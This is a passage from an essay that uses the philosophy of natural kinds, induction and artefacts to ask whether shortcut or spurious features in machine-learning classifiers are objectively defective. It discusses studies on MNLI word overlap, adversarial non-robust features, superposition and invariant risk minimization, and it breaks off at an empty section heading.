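The third pair is easier to compare, because one can write down what it takes for two sentences to overlap or for one to entail the other. It has also been studied in experiments. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues looked at models trained on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They suspected that models learned three crude rules from these pairs. For each rule, the table gives an error it leads to and the number of training pairs that support or contradict it.

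| Rule: answer "entails" if the hypothesis… | Example of an error | Pairs for | Pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical part of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

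The word-overlap rule gave the right answer for about 89% of the training pairs it applied to. To find out whether models used such rules, the researchers made 30,000 new pairs from 30 templates, with ten templates for each rule. The rules gave the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers tested four models, including BERT, then one of the best language models. All four were almost always right when the rule was right, but when it was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%.

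The models' errors depended heavily on the training data. When the researchers added pairs built from the same templates to the training set, performance improved greatly. The main exception was a model that ignored word order and so could not tell who had paid whom.

Chance also affected how much models relied on word overlap. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Word overlap was equally natural in every run, so its naturalness can't explain why some runs relied on it more than others.

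Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* that shortcuts, including word overlap, still reduced the accuracy of large language models, and that asking the models to reason step by step helped. Many models of 2025 and 2026 reason at length before answering, so they probably make fewer such errors, though this is an inference from older systems.

#### Comparing the two definitions

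The definitions of overlap and entailment look surprisingly similar:

- **Overlap:** for every word w, if w occurs in the hypothesis, w occurs in the premise.
- **Entailment:** for every possible situation s, if the premise is true in s, the hypothesis is true in s.

They have the same logical form and nearly the same length, but they differ in how much it takes to spell out "occurs in" and "is true in".

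A computer can check whether a word occurs in a sentence by comparing strings of letters, so the whole overlap test takes a few lines of code. Given the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", the test finds "the", "doctor", "paid" and "actor" in the premise and returns yes. It also returns yes for "The actor paid the doctor", which, unlike the first hypothesis, follows from the premise.

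To tell these cases apart, a program must work out when each sentence is true. It must recognise that "was paid by" makes the actor the payer, while "The doctor paid the actor" makes the doctor the payer. It can then find a situation in which only one of the sentences is true, such as one where the actor pays the doctor and the doctor pays nobody. A test that worked for all English sentences would need many more grammar rules, as well as the meanings of words. For example, "Ali owns a spaniel" entails "Ali owns a dog" because of what "spaniel" means, although "dog" does not occur in the premise.

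If letters and words are the starting vocabulary, overlap has by far the shorter definition. By this measure the shortcut uses the more natural property, contrary to the view that spurious features are less natural.

The comparison changes if we start from physics, because physics has no terms for letters or words. The word "doctor" can be ink on paper, a sound or a pattern of charges in a memory chip. These are the same word because of how people use them, not because they share a simple physical property. A physical definition of overlap would therefore have to describe speakers and their conventions before adding the few lines of code.

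Defining entailment between sentences would require all of this too, plus an account of how those conventions determine when sentences are true. The definition would probably still be longer than the definition of overlap. But the two would share a very long part, so overlap's advantage would be much smaller relative to their total length.

One way to reverse the result is to define entailment between propositions, which are what sentences express. Lewis treats a proposition as a class of possible worlds. The proposition that Ali owns a spaniel entails the proposition that Ali owns a dog because every world in which Ali owns a spaniel is one in which Ali owns a dog. This definition requires no account of words or speakers, so it may be much shorter than a physical definition of overlap. But a language model receives sentences, not propositions, and the definition leaves out how to work out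 which propositions the sentences express, which is most of what makes the task hard.

### Ranking properties by similarity

Lewis's 1983 paper suggests another approach, which Schwarz considers perhaps the best of Lewis's ideas about degrees of naturalness. On this approach, a property can be fairly natural even if the things that have it do not share one basic property, as long as their basic properties resemble each other. Green things, for example, reflect light in similar ways.

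To turn this into a measure, let d(x, y) be a number for how unlike two things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several quantities that one could then use, including:

- **spread:** the largest value of d between two things that have the property;
- **gap:** the smallest value of d between a thing that has the property and a thing that lacks it.

A natural property would have a small spread and a large gap. On this measure, cows plausibly rank above grassland. Two cows have similar anatomy, body chemistry and digestion. An alpine pasture and a savannah both have grass, but their soil, climate and animals may be very different. Grassland also shades gradually into scrub or marsh, while few animals are halfway between a cow and a horse.

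Lewis also thinks that belonging only to things with clear boundaries helps make a property more natural. His example is a cat called Bruce. Where Bruce ends, the density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly. Cows have such boundaries, but grassland often does not.

Similarity does not rank shape and texture as clearly. An elephant can share its shape with a statue, a balloon or a soft toy, and its texture with wallpaper or the repainted cat in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. In either case, the things can have little else in common. A shared shape does not obviously make things more alike overall than a shared texture does.

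The answer for entailment depends on which similarities count. Pairs of sentences with overlapping words look alike on the page. Pairs in which the premise entails the hypothesis may look nothing alike, but they share a logical relation, so anyone who accepts the premise is committed to the hypothesis. Either similarity could be a reasonable basis for grouping the pairs.

Dorr and Hawthorne raise this problem for similarity in general. When people judge which of two people is more like a third, they may go by appearance in one conversation and personality in another. Dorr and Hawthorne point out that saying every respect counts, without saying how much, would not settle whether Bill Clinton is more like Albert Einstein or Fred Astaire. An engineer could decide that logical similarities matter more than similarities of spelling, but the ranking would then depend on the engineer's purposes,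 and naturalness was supposed to avoid that dependence.

Ranking properties by spread would also have the odd consequence that being a cow with one white ear is at least as natural as being a cow, because cows with one white ear have a smaller spread than cows in general. Dorr and Hawthorne note that if spread were all that mattered, the most natural properties would be complete descriptions that only exact duplicates could satisfy. Adding the gap helps rule these out, but then someone has to decide how much weight to give the gap.

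### Whether one ranking can do all the jobs

Definition length and similarity give different results for grassland and for overlap, and Dorr and Hawthorne argue that such conflicts may occur throughout the theory. They list eleven roles that Lewis gives to naturalness and ask how many of them a single ranking could fill, rather than whether natural properties exist. They don't take a side, but they find many combinations of roles that may be impossible to satisfy together.

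Negation is one case where definition length and similarity conflict as measures of naturalness. The definition of "not a cow" is only one symbol longer than that of "cow", so by length the two are almost equally natural. But things that are not cows include teapots, glaciers and violins, which have very little in common. The same conflict arises with "or". The definition of "cow or teapot" need not be much longer than those of its parts, but it groups together very different things.

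The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a geometric example of the difficulty. Suppose that the dissimilarity between two things is the sum of the naturalness scores of all the properties that one has and the other lacks. Now take three triangles that each have two one-metre sides, with third sides of 1 metre, 1.01 metres and 1.1 metres respectively. Only the first is equilateral, a property that should get a high score because its definition is very simple. The formula may therefore make the first triangle less similar to the second than the second is to the third, even though a difference of one centimetre should matter less than a difference of nine.

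The most important problem for machine learning concerns induction. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson distinguishes the naturalness that matters for laws and objective similarity from the naturalness that matters for prediction. People easily generalise about colours, although colours play no central role in the laws of nature. Being an electron is highly natural, but Weatherson argues that someone who didn't know this could not safely infer the mass of all electrons from the mass of a few.

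Dorr and Hawthorne reply that this treats the connection with induction too simply. They suggest that naturalness might apply to whole ways of assigning probabilities rather than to single properties. A reasonable person's starting probabilities would be an average of many such assignments, with more weight on the more natural ones. We might then not need to say how well each property supports prediction. This view still connects naturalness with induction, but it no longer directly determines whether grass is a worse feature than horns.

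Pruss (2021) argues in *Naturalness and induction* that even green is too complicated for definition length to explain induction. Roughly, something is green if the visible light it reflects or emits peaks at around 540 nanometres. But some objects, such as a red LED that looks white when off, emit one colour and reflect another. A full definition must say how to combine the two and under what conditions, so it will be long.

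Pruss compares green with an invented property, "eblite". Something is eblite if it exists wholly before 2100 and emits no visible light, or exists wholly after 2100 and glows white. Eblite is easier to define in physical terms than green. Every snowflake anyone has observed is eblite, but we shouldn't conclude that snowflakes will glow after 2100. If short definitions made properties good for induction, eblite would be better for induction than green.

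A defender of definition length could object that a calendar date is not a term of physics. But the example would be harder to dismiss if Pruss replaced 2100 with a simpler physical boundary, such as the time when the universe reaches a certain average density.

Pruss proposes distinguishing what is natural in itself from what is natural for us. For people, definitions would start from properties they can observe directly, so green would be more natural for us than eblite. For a neural network, they might start from pixel values or words, and the short tests for green pixels and word overlap would then be natural for it.

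Lewis's notion may still be useful. Sider (2024), in *Crash Course on Naturalness*, thinks the best reason to accept it is that it helps with many different problems. For example, mathematicians can define infinitely many functions that behave like distances between points, and naturalness offers a way to say which of them describe the real structure of space. Eddon and Meacham (2015), in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, try instead to revise Lewis's accounts to work without perfectly natural properties.

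The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even very sceptical answers to Dorr and Hawthorne's question do not imply that similarity is a matter of opinion. Without a single ranking, there could still be several objective ones, each suited to a different job. Anyone who calls spurious features less natural would then have to say which ranking they mean and why it matters for classifiers.

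### Why a fixed ranking does not fit spurious features

Even if philosophers agreed on a single ranking, it could not match spuriousness, which changes with the task. With the bird classifier, the background is spurious for one task and the birds' characteristics are spurious for another. If spurious features were always less natural than intended ones, each of these features would have to be less natural than the other, which is impossible if naturalness does not depend on anyone's interests.

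Lewis's notion therefore does not support the general claim that spurious features are less natural. The claim might be right if limited to natural tasks, with sorting birds by species counted as a more natural task than sorting pictures by habitat. But that would not help an ecologist who wants to find wetlands, because a model that relied on ducks would still be using a shortcut, however natural a kind ducks are.

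The notion is more useful for criticising learned rules. For example, a mixed rule might accept a rough likeness to a cow on grass but only a close likeness elsewhere. Its definition is longer than that of "looks like a cow" because it adds conditions about grass. The things it accepts are also likely to be more varied than cows. Both measures therefore rank it below "cow", whatever the designer wants. But it may still be the more accurate rule where most cows stand on grass, because the background is useful evidence about animals that are hard to see.

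## Fitness for induction: grue, kinds and artefacts

A property may also be natural in the sense that it is fit for induction, wherever it falls in Lewis's ranking. Philosophers call a property projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman argued that some properties are not projectible and that it is hard to say why.

### Green and grue

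Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined is green. That seems to be good evidence that all emeralds are green. Goodman then invented the word "grue". Choose a time t, such as the end of this year. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, so the same observations fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. But that hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined next year will be blue. (No emerald has to change colour. The ones still in the ground would have been blue all along.)

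Whether "grue" or "green" looks contrived depends on the starting vocabulary. Goodman argued this in reply to the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date and "green" doesn't. He invented another word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would then object that "green" is the word that mentions a date. This dependence on vocabulary is also a problem for definition length as a measure of naturalness.

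Goodman's answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, and he held that this record is the only reason to prefer green. Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that the record might be an accident of history. If so, it describes our habits but gives us no reason to expect them to succeed.

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) traced the habits to an "innate flair" for kinds, which he explained by evolution. Green things strike us as alike because ancestors who noticed such similarities made better predictions and left more descendants. But those ancestors all lived before t, so a sense of similarity tuned to grue would have served them equally well. Quine could reply that he takes biology for granted and isn't trying to justify induction from nothing. Even so, his explanation covers only creatures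 with our evolutionary history. A network that starts from random parameters has inherited no sense of similarity, so how it generalises depends on its inductive bias instead.

### How far a shortcut resembles grue

We can compare the cow classifier's problem with Goodman's. For simplicity, suppose that all the training pictures of cows show grass and no other training pictures do.

| | Emeralds | Cow pictures |
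|---|---|---|
| Evidence so far | All examined emeralds are green | All cows stand on grass, and no other picture shows any |
| Two rules that fit | "Emeralds are green"; "emeralds are grue" | "Cow" for the animal; "cow" for the grass |
| Effect of more evidence like this | Fits both rules | Fits both rules |
| Where the rules disagree | Emeralds first examined after t | A cow on a beach, an empty meadow |

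With both grue and spurious features, something besides the evidence has to favour one rule over another. But grue is gerrymandered in a way that grass is not. Grue things examined before t are green and the rest are blue, so the two groups don't look alike. Grass in the training pictures looks much like grass anywhere else, and a model that relies on it applies the same test to new pictures as to old ones, but the link between grass and cows changes. Elephant skin is no more contrived than grass, and both are about as entrenched in everyday prediction as "cow" or "elephant".

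The two problems also differ in whether researchers can collect data to distinguish the competing features. No emerald examined before t can distinguish green from grue, because the definition of grue rules it out. But researchers can already photograph cows on beaches, which separates the animal from its usual background.

A closer counterpart of grue would be a rule that labels every training picture correctly and every other picture incorrectly. Its behaviour changes at a boundary that has nothing to do with animals. It fails an ordinary i.i.d. test, whereas shortcuts pass. So a learner that ignored all grue-like properties would avoid some absurd rules, but it would still have to choose whether to label pictures by the cow or by the grass.

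### Kinds as clusters of properties

Cows may be better than grass for prediction for reasons unrelated to gerrymandering. The philosopher Richard Boyd held that natural kinds are clusters of properties that a common cause keeps together. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) explain in *Conceptual spaces* that he wanted to allow for biological species, which change and have vague boundaries. No single property has to be essential. A cow without horns is still a cow, because ancestry, genes and development produce most of the usual properties.

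Cows share a large bundle of properties. Someone who learns that an animal is a cow can predict, among many other things, that it has hooves and a stomach with four compartments, that it chews the cud, and that its pregnancies last about nine months. Learning that something is a "thing photographed on grass" tells us much less. It was probably outdoors and in daylight, but it might be a cow, a tent or a wedding guest, and no common cause gives these things other shared properties.

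This comparison is uneven, so it doesn't establish an objective difference between a good feature and a bad one. It sets a kind of animal against a miscellaneous collection of things grouped by where they were standing. Grassland is itself a rich kind, from which an ecologist can predict a good deal about soil, rainfall, insects and birds. It also has causes that maintain it, so it does well by Boyd's standard. Fire and grazing kill young trees, which leaves the grass in full light, and the grass feeds the grazers and fuels the fires.

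According to Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, Goodman thought that nothing general can be said about kinds except that some are relevant for some purposes, although facts about nature may be what makes them relevant. Boyd moved in a similar direction. Scholz and Vosgerau report that he later tied naturalness to particular scientific disciplines and accepted several legitimate ways of dividing up the world.

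Boyd's account is more useful if we ask whether a feature belongs to the same cluster as the label. The causes that make an animal a cow also give it hooves and a muzzle. Grass belongs to another cluster, and farming and diet connect the two. Moving a cow to a beach breaks that connection, but the cow still has hooves. If an ecologist wants to find grassland instead, the cow is the unreliable feature, because it can leave. The metal token in the X-rays likewise belongs to a cluster with a particular hospital and its patients, not with the disease. People choose the label, but causes then determine which features belong to its cluster.

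This test does not count against texture, however. An elephant's skin comes from the same genes and growth as its outline, so a classifier that relies on skin is using part of the right cluster. If that is a mistake, Boyd's account doesn't explain why. The account also doesn't help much with word overlap, because no common cause holds together all the pairs of sentences in which one entails the other.

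### Convex regions of a similarity space

Peter Gärdenfors, who works on the theory of concepts, proposed a geometrical test for whether a property is natural. He represents things as points in a space, with more similar things closer together. Researchers can construct such a space from people's judgements of similarity. The space for colour has three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness. Gärdenfors requires a natural property to occupy a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

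Grue fails this test. Let hue run from 0 (pure green) to 1 (pure blue), with anything below 0.5 counting as green, and add a dimension for the date when someone first examines the thing.

- Point A has hue 0 and a date 90 years before t. It is green and examined before t, so it is grue.
- Point B has hue 1 and a date 10 years after t. It is blue and not examined before t, so it is grue.
- The point 70% of the way from A to B has hue 0.7 and a date 20 years before t. It is blue but examined before t, so it is not grue.

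Green is convex, because any point between two hues below 0.5 is also below 0.5, whatever the date. But this depends on the choice of dimensions. If we replaced hue with a scale running from grue to bleen, grue would be convex and green would not. Gärdenfors raised this worry himself, asking whether we could choose a space that makes our favourite properties natural. He relies on human psychology to fix the dimensions and on evolution to explain why that psychology works, so his answer faces the same difficulty as Quine's.

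Grass and elephant skin probably pass as well. A surface halfway between two grassy ones is presumably grassy, and one halfway between two patches of wrinkled grey skin is presumably wrinkled and grey. "Cow" does reasonably well in a space built from human judgements, since an animal halfway between a Jersey cow and a Highland cow is still a cow.

In the space of raw pixel values, the shortcut does better because it picks out a convex region, while "cow" does not. The point halfway between two pictures is their pixel-by-pixel average. A crude test for grassland is whether the lower half of a picture is greener on average than some threshold. If two pictures pass this test, their average will too. But the average of two cow photographs is a double exposure rather than an ordinary picture of a cow.

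Convexity is more informative about learned rules. Suppose a classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1 for likeness to a cow (the cow score) and for amount of grass (the grass score). One rule accepts pictures with a cow score above a cutoff, which is 0.5 if the grass score is above 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise. It accepts a picture with cow score 0.6 and grass score 0.6, and another with cow score 0.96 and grass score 0, but rejects the point halfway between them, which has cow score 0.78 and grass score 0.3. The rule is therefore not convex, which fits the idea that it picks out an odd class.

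However, the region becomes convex if we change the rule slightly, so that the classifier accepts a picture whenever likeness plus half the grass score exceeds 0.9. The boundary is then a straight line, but the rule still accepts worse likenesses on grass than on sand. Many classifiers add up evidence in roughly this way at their last step, and this use of grass would not count against them on the test.

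It does give the expected answer for the stars and moons. Stars appeared in two opposite corners of the canvas, and a line from one to the other can pass through a moon corner. The position rule is therefore not convex, but the fully connected network still learned it.

Scholz and Vosgerau object that convexity measures how economical a concept is for a mind to use, which they call "cognitive sparseness", whereas naturalness should depend on the world. The concept "orc" may be just as convex as "horse", even though orcs don't exist. Gärdenfors concedes that functional properties are a puzzle for his theory, because things with the same function need not look alike. This seriously limits how well the theory applies to image classifiers, whose labels often include things defined by their function, such as chairs.

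### Predictive features that people cannot see

People can recognise grass, skin and shape, but they cannot recognise some of the other features that networks use. Researchers discovered this through adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In a well-known case that Buckner describes, a network labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after researchers added a pattern too faint for people to notice.

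An example made to fool one network often fools others, sometimes into the same wrong answer. This is hard to explain if each network has memorised its own meaningless noise from the training data, as many researchers first thought.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns really do predict the label. They treat a feature as a function f that gives each picture x a number. If the label y is +1 or −1, and E stands for the average over pictures, then:

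- f is **useful** if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0;
- f is **robustly useful** if E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where δ is any change that an attacker may make to the picture.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but tiny changes to a picture can make it uninformative or misleading.

A fragile feature can predict very well. Suppose that cats and dogs differ by 10 units on average in one measurement, and that individual animals typically vary by 5 units around their average. In a second measurement, the averages differ by only 0.2, but individuals typically vary by only 0.02. The averages are two standard deviations apart in the first measurement and ten in the second, so the second predicts the species better. It is also easier to fake, because a change of 0.2 is enough to give an average cat the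 value of an average dog. Ilyas and colleagues proved a result of this sort for a simple model with two bell-shaped distributions, in which vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter for telling the categories apart and the distances that limit the attacker.

#### Training on labels that look wrong

To test the idea on photographs, the researchers trained a new network without giving it any correctly labelled pictures in the ordinary sense:

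1. They trained a network normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target category and altered the picture very slightly until the network put it there. To a person, a cat still looked like a cat.
3. They gave the altered picture the target label, such as "deer".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs that neither network had trained on.

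If the alterations had exploited only meaningless quirks of the original network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real deer. The researchers also ran the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
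| Altered, with one fixed target for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The bottom row, for fixed targets, has the lowest scores but is the strongest evidence. With random targets, an alteration can slightly strengthen a visible feature of the target category, and the new network might learn from that. With fixed targets, all the cats might be labelled "deer", so a network that learned to recognise the visible features of cats would call ordinary cats deer. The new network still gave the correct answer far more often than chance, so it must have learned something else that distinguishes the categories.

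"Containments", a gerrymandered candidate for this something else, can't account for the fixed-target result. The machine-learning researcher Gabriel Goh described them as combining a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one, and Buckner compares them to grue. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that an attack would flip only the useless part, leaving the useful part tied to the wrong label, and that a network that learned this combination would do badly on ordinary pictures.

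Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". They regard adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes to a picture count as small. Their conclusion challenges the hope that a good enough learner would prefer the features we find natural. A standard loss function that rewards accuracy alone does not favour those features over equally predictive ones.

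The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the results show only that the patterns predict the label within that collection. The patterns may come from fur or feathers, or from the cameras and image compression that happened to go with each category. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, makes a distinction that an i.i.d. test like this one cannot detect. A fine pattern in knitted fabric might be a good sign of a sweater anywhere, even if no person uses it, while a colour that happens to be common among the sweaters in one dataset is spurious.

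### Buckner's third class

Buckner sees the result as a new version of Goodman's riddle. By definition, an adversarial change alters a network's answer but not a person's, so these features lie outside the sense of similarity that Quine described. But they support successful predictions about new pictures, as a projectible property should. Quine expected mature science to leave our inborn sense of similarity behind, and Buckner suggests that networks may offer another starting point. For example, the patterns that help networks predict how proteins fold may also be too complex and spread out for people to grasp.

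He resists the conclusion that every predictive pattern belongs to the thing we are studying. Besides signal and noise there are artefacts, patterns that arise when the method of processing interacts with the world. Unlike noise, they can repeat reliably and carry information, but they are easy to misread.

Lens flare is an everyday example of an artefact. Bright light scatters inside a camera and leaves streaks or discs on the photograph. These are a good guide to where the light source is, but they don't depict objects in the scene.

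The Gibbs overshoot is a mathematical example. A Fourier series represents a signal as a sum of smooth waves. If the signal jumps, as a square wave does, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but does not remove it, and its height approaches about 9% of the jump. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

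A pattern we can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us may contain striking contrasts for another bird. Those contrasts may help explain its choice of mate. Buckner counts them as real patterns in the plumage, and a pattern we can't see in a photograph might be real in the same way.

#### Whether artefacts depend on purpose

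Buckner admits that artefacts are not simply bad features, because people often define an artefact as an unwanted product of processing, and what is unwanted depends on the purpose. Being an artefact is therefore not clearly the objective defect that "spurious" seemed to name. A film director may add lens flares for effect, which makes them part of the intended picture. Someone measuring heart rate may welcome the Gibbs overshoot because it makes sudden changes in the signal easier to find, but someone using the same signal to set a pacemaker's voltage could make a dangerous mistake by including it.

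Each person's purpose affects whether the overshoot is a nuisance, but the overshoot comes from the same mathematics for both. It would be clearer to call a pattern an artefact because of its origin and to decide separately whether it is useful. Whether a pattern is an artefact would then be an objective matter, but being an artefact would not always be a fault.

The standard shortcuts are not artefacts in this sense. The grass in the field and the metal token beside the patient were physically present when the images were made. A network that relies on them detects something real but makes a poor inference from it. Buckner's class therefore helps with patterns nobody can identify, but much less with the cases that the term "shortcut" was introduced to describe.

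#### Three ways to find out

Buckner suggests three ways of telling artefacts from real patterns:

- **Origin.** Find out what produces the pattern. Some image generators used to leave a faint checkerboard in their pictures, and researchers traced it to the spacing of one operation in the network. They could then predict the checkerboard and reduce it.
- **Agreement between methods.** See whether very different methods find the same pattern. Sociologists do this when no single survey method is trustworthy.
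- **Intervention.** Change the pattern and see whether anything else changes. Sunlight flickering through the trees of a German forest used to give Buckner a migraine aura, so the aura predicted that he was cycling there. Taking medicine for it would have changed nothing about the forest.

In the journal version of the paper, Buckner drops the test of intervention and recommends judging features by several kinds of explanatory power, such as precision and fit with other theories, even if people cannot grasp the features.

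### Whether the unseen features survive

The test of agreement has received the most direct attention. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features stay useful under other training objectives. They made pictures containing only the non-robust features of a network trained to predict labels. They then trained new networks on these pictures in four ways:

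- predicting labels, as before;
- contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent altered versions of one picture alike;
- filling in hidden parts of pictures;
- removing noise that the researchers had added.

They fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on ordinary pictures. A score of 1 means the restricted pictures were as useful as the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. The non-robust features worked well for predicting labels and much worse for the other objectives. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between objectives, even when the architecture was the same.

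Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful within one way of learning and nearly useless outside it. The results support Buckner's suspicion that processing plays a part. But a score of 0.307 is probably still better than guessing, which would score between about 0.1 and 0.2 on ten categories. Disagreement between methods is also weaker evidence than agreement. A person and a bird disagree about dull plumage because one of them lacks a receptor, and a network that learns by filling in gaps may likewise miss a real pattern that its training objective doesn't reward.

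Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, with similar results, and added a narrower test of agreement between networks. For each network they attacked, they trained four others in the same way from different random starting points. If an altered picture also changed the other networks' outputs, they took the attack to have used a feature of the data. If the picture hardly affected those outputs, they called it a bug in the attacked network.

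The experiments found both sorts. When each pixel could change by at most 3 of its 255 brightness levels, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had little effect on the other four networks. When the limit was 8 levels, only 0.2% did. Bugs were also easier to undo. Small crops, flips and rotations restored the original answer for about 86% of attacks made specifically to leave other networks unaffected, whereas about 95% of ordinary attacks still worked after the same changes.

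Engstrom and colleagues had already accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, so this refines their view. It has little bearing on artefacts, since five networks with the same architecture and training could all share one, just as five cameras with the same lens would produce the same flare.

Another experiment by Crawford and colleagues concerns where a network's features come from. Ilyas and colleagues had made pictures that mainly contained the features of an attack-resistant network, then used ordinary training on those pictures to produce a new network that was fairly resistant. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, the new network kept 2.0% accuracy against attacks of 8 brightness levels, while a network trained directly to resist attacks kept 61.6%. The new network relied on fragile features again, apparently because robust features can be built out of them. Crawford and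 colleagues infer that features depend on both the task and how a network processes its input.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples come from superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and small pushes on several of them can add up to a large error. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed how well the model resisted attacks, and training the model to resist attacks changed the amount of superposition. Training an ordinary image network to resist attacks also changed its superposition.

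A follow-up connects this apparent artefact of storage with real features of the data. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together.

In an artificial dataset whose features the researchers knew in advance, the network dropped exactly the non-robust features. So a pattern can be present in the data but easy to exploit because of how a network stores it. Tracing the pattern's origin therefore need not place it wholly on one side of Buckner's line.

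Intervention is harder to try on photographs. Editing a picture of a cat doesn't change the cat, whether the edit removes a faint pattern or the ears, so a fair test would have to change the animal or its surroundings and check whether the pattern changed too. Buckner thinks protein folding offers a better opportunity. If chemists could produce a chosen fold by altering the pattern that a network relies on, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is not a mere artefact.

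## Causation and stability across environments

Buckner proposed intervention as a way to tell real patterns from artefacts, and it can also test the link between a feature and a label. Moving a cow from a pasture to a beach removes the grass from the photograph, but the animal is still a cow. Similarly, replacing the cow with a camel leaves the grass in place. Although cows and grass occur together in the training pictures, changing one doesn't change the other.

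The strongest case that spuriousness is an objective defect defines it by causation or by stability across environments. In the causal version, a feature is spurious if its link to the label is not causal. In the stability version, it is spurious if that link holds in some environments and fails in others. Neither version depends on what a designer wanted. Both also help explain why the metal token stopped predicting pneumonia at new hospitals, which the intent view could not explain. The token and the pneumonia rate each depended on the hospital, and neither affected the other.

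Few of the papers that Bell and Wang surveyed define "spurious" causally, but a well-known proposal links the causal definition to one based on stability. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) discuss a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training images are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so the network can reduce its training error by telling pastures from deserts. They suggest that a correlation is spurious when we don't expect it to continue as it has so far, and that stable correlations are the ones that reflect causes.

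### When grass is the better guide

A small calculation shows what kind of mistake a network makes when it relies on grass. Suppose that half the pictures show cows and half show camels. Grass matches the label in 95% of them, with 95% of the cows standing on grass and 95% of the camels standing elsewhere. A shape detector, which looks only at the animal's outline, correctly identifies 90% of the cows and 90% of the camels. Within each class, the detector is equally accurate on and off grass.

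Now take a picture with grass in which the detector answers "camel". It could have come about in two ways:

- the animal is a cow, the grass matches and the detector is wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095;
- the animal is a camel, the grass misleads and the detector is right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045.

When there is grass but the detector answers "camel", the odds are 19 to 9 that the animal is a cow, a probability of about 68%. By symmetry, the odds are the same for a camel when there is no grass and the detector answers "cow". A learner that follows the grass whenever the two disagree is therefore making the best inference from the training data. It will be right 95% of the time on similar pictures, compared with 90% for a learner that follows shape.

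If g is the share of pictures in which grass matches the label, following grass is better only when g × 0.10 is greater than (1 − g) × 0.90, which means g is above 90%. The table shows what happens when g falls and the detector stays just as good.

| Grass matches the label | Right when following grass | Right when following shape | Odds for grass against shape when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
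| 95% | 95% | 90% | 19 to 9 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 1 to 9 |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 1 to 171 |

The rule "follow the grass" is the same in every row. Whether it is good or bad depends on the environment where someone uses it, and nobody can tell from the training pictures which row comes next.

Even moderate doubt about that can justify preferring shape. Suppose most future pictures will resemble the training pictures, but a share q will come from places where grass matches only half the time. Grass's average match rate is then 0.95 − 0.45q, which drops below 90% once q exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. A designer who expects a larger share than that should prefer the shape detector, although it did worse in training.

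### Background experiments

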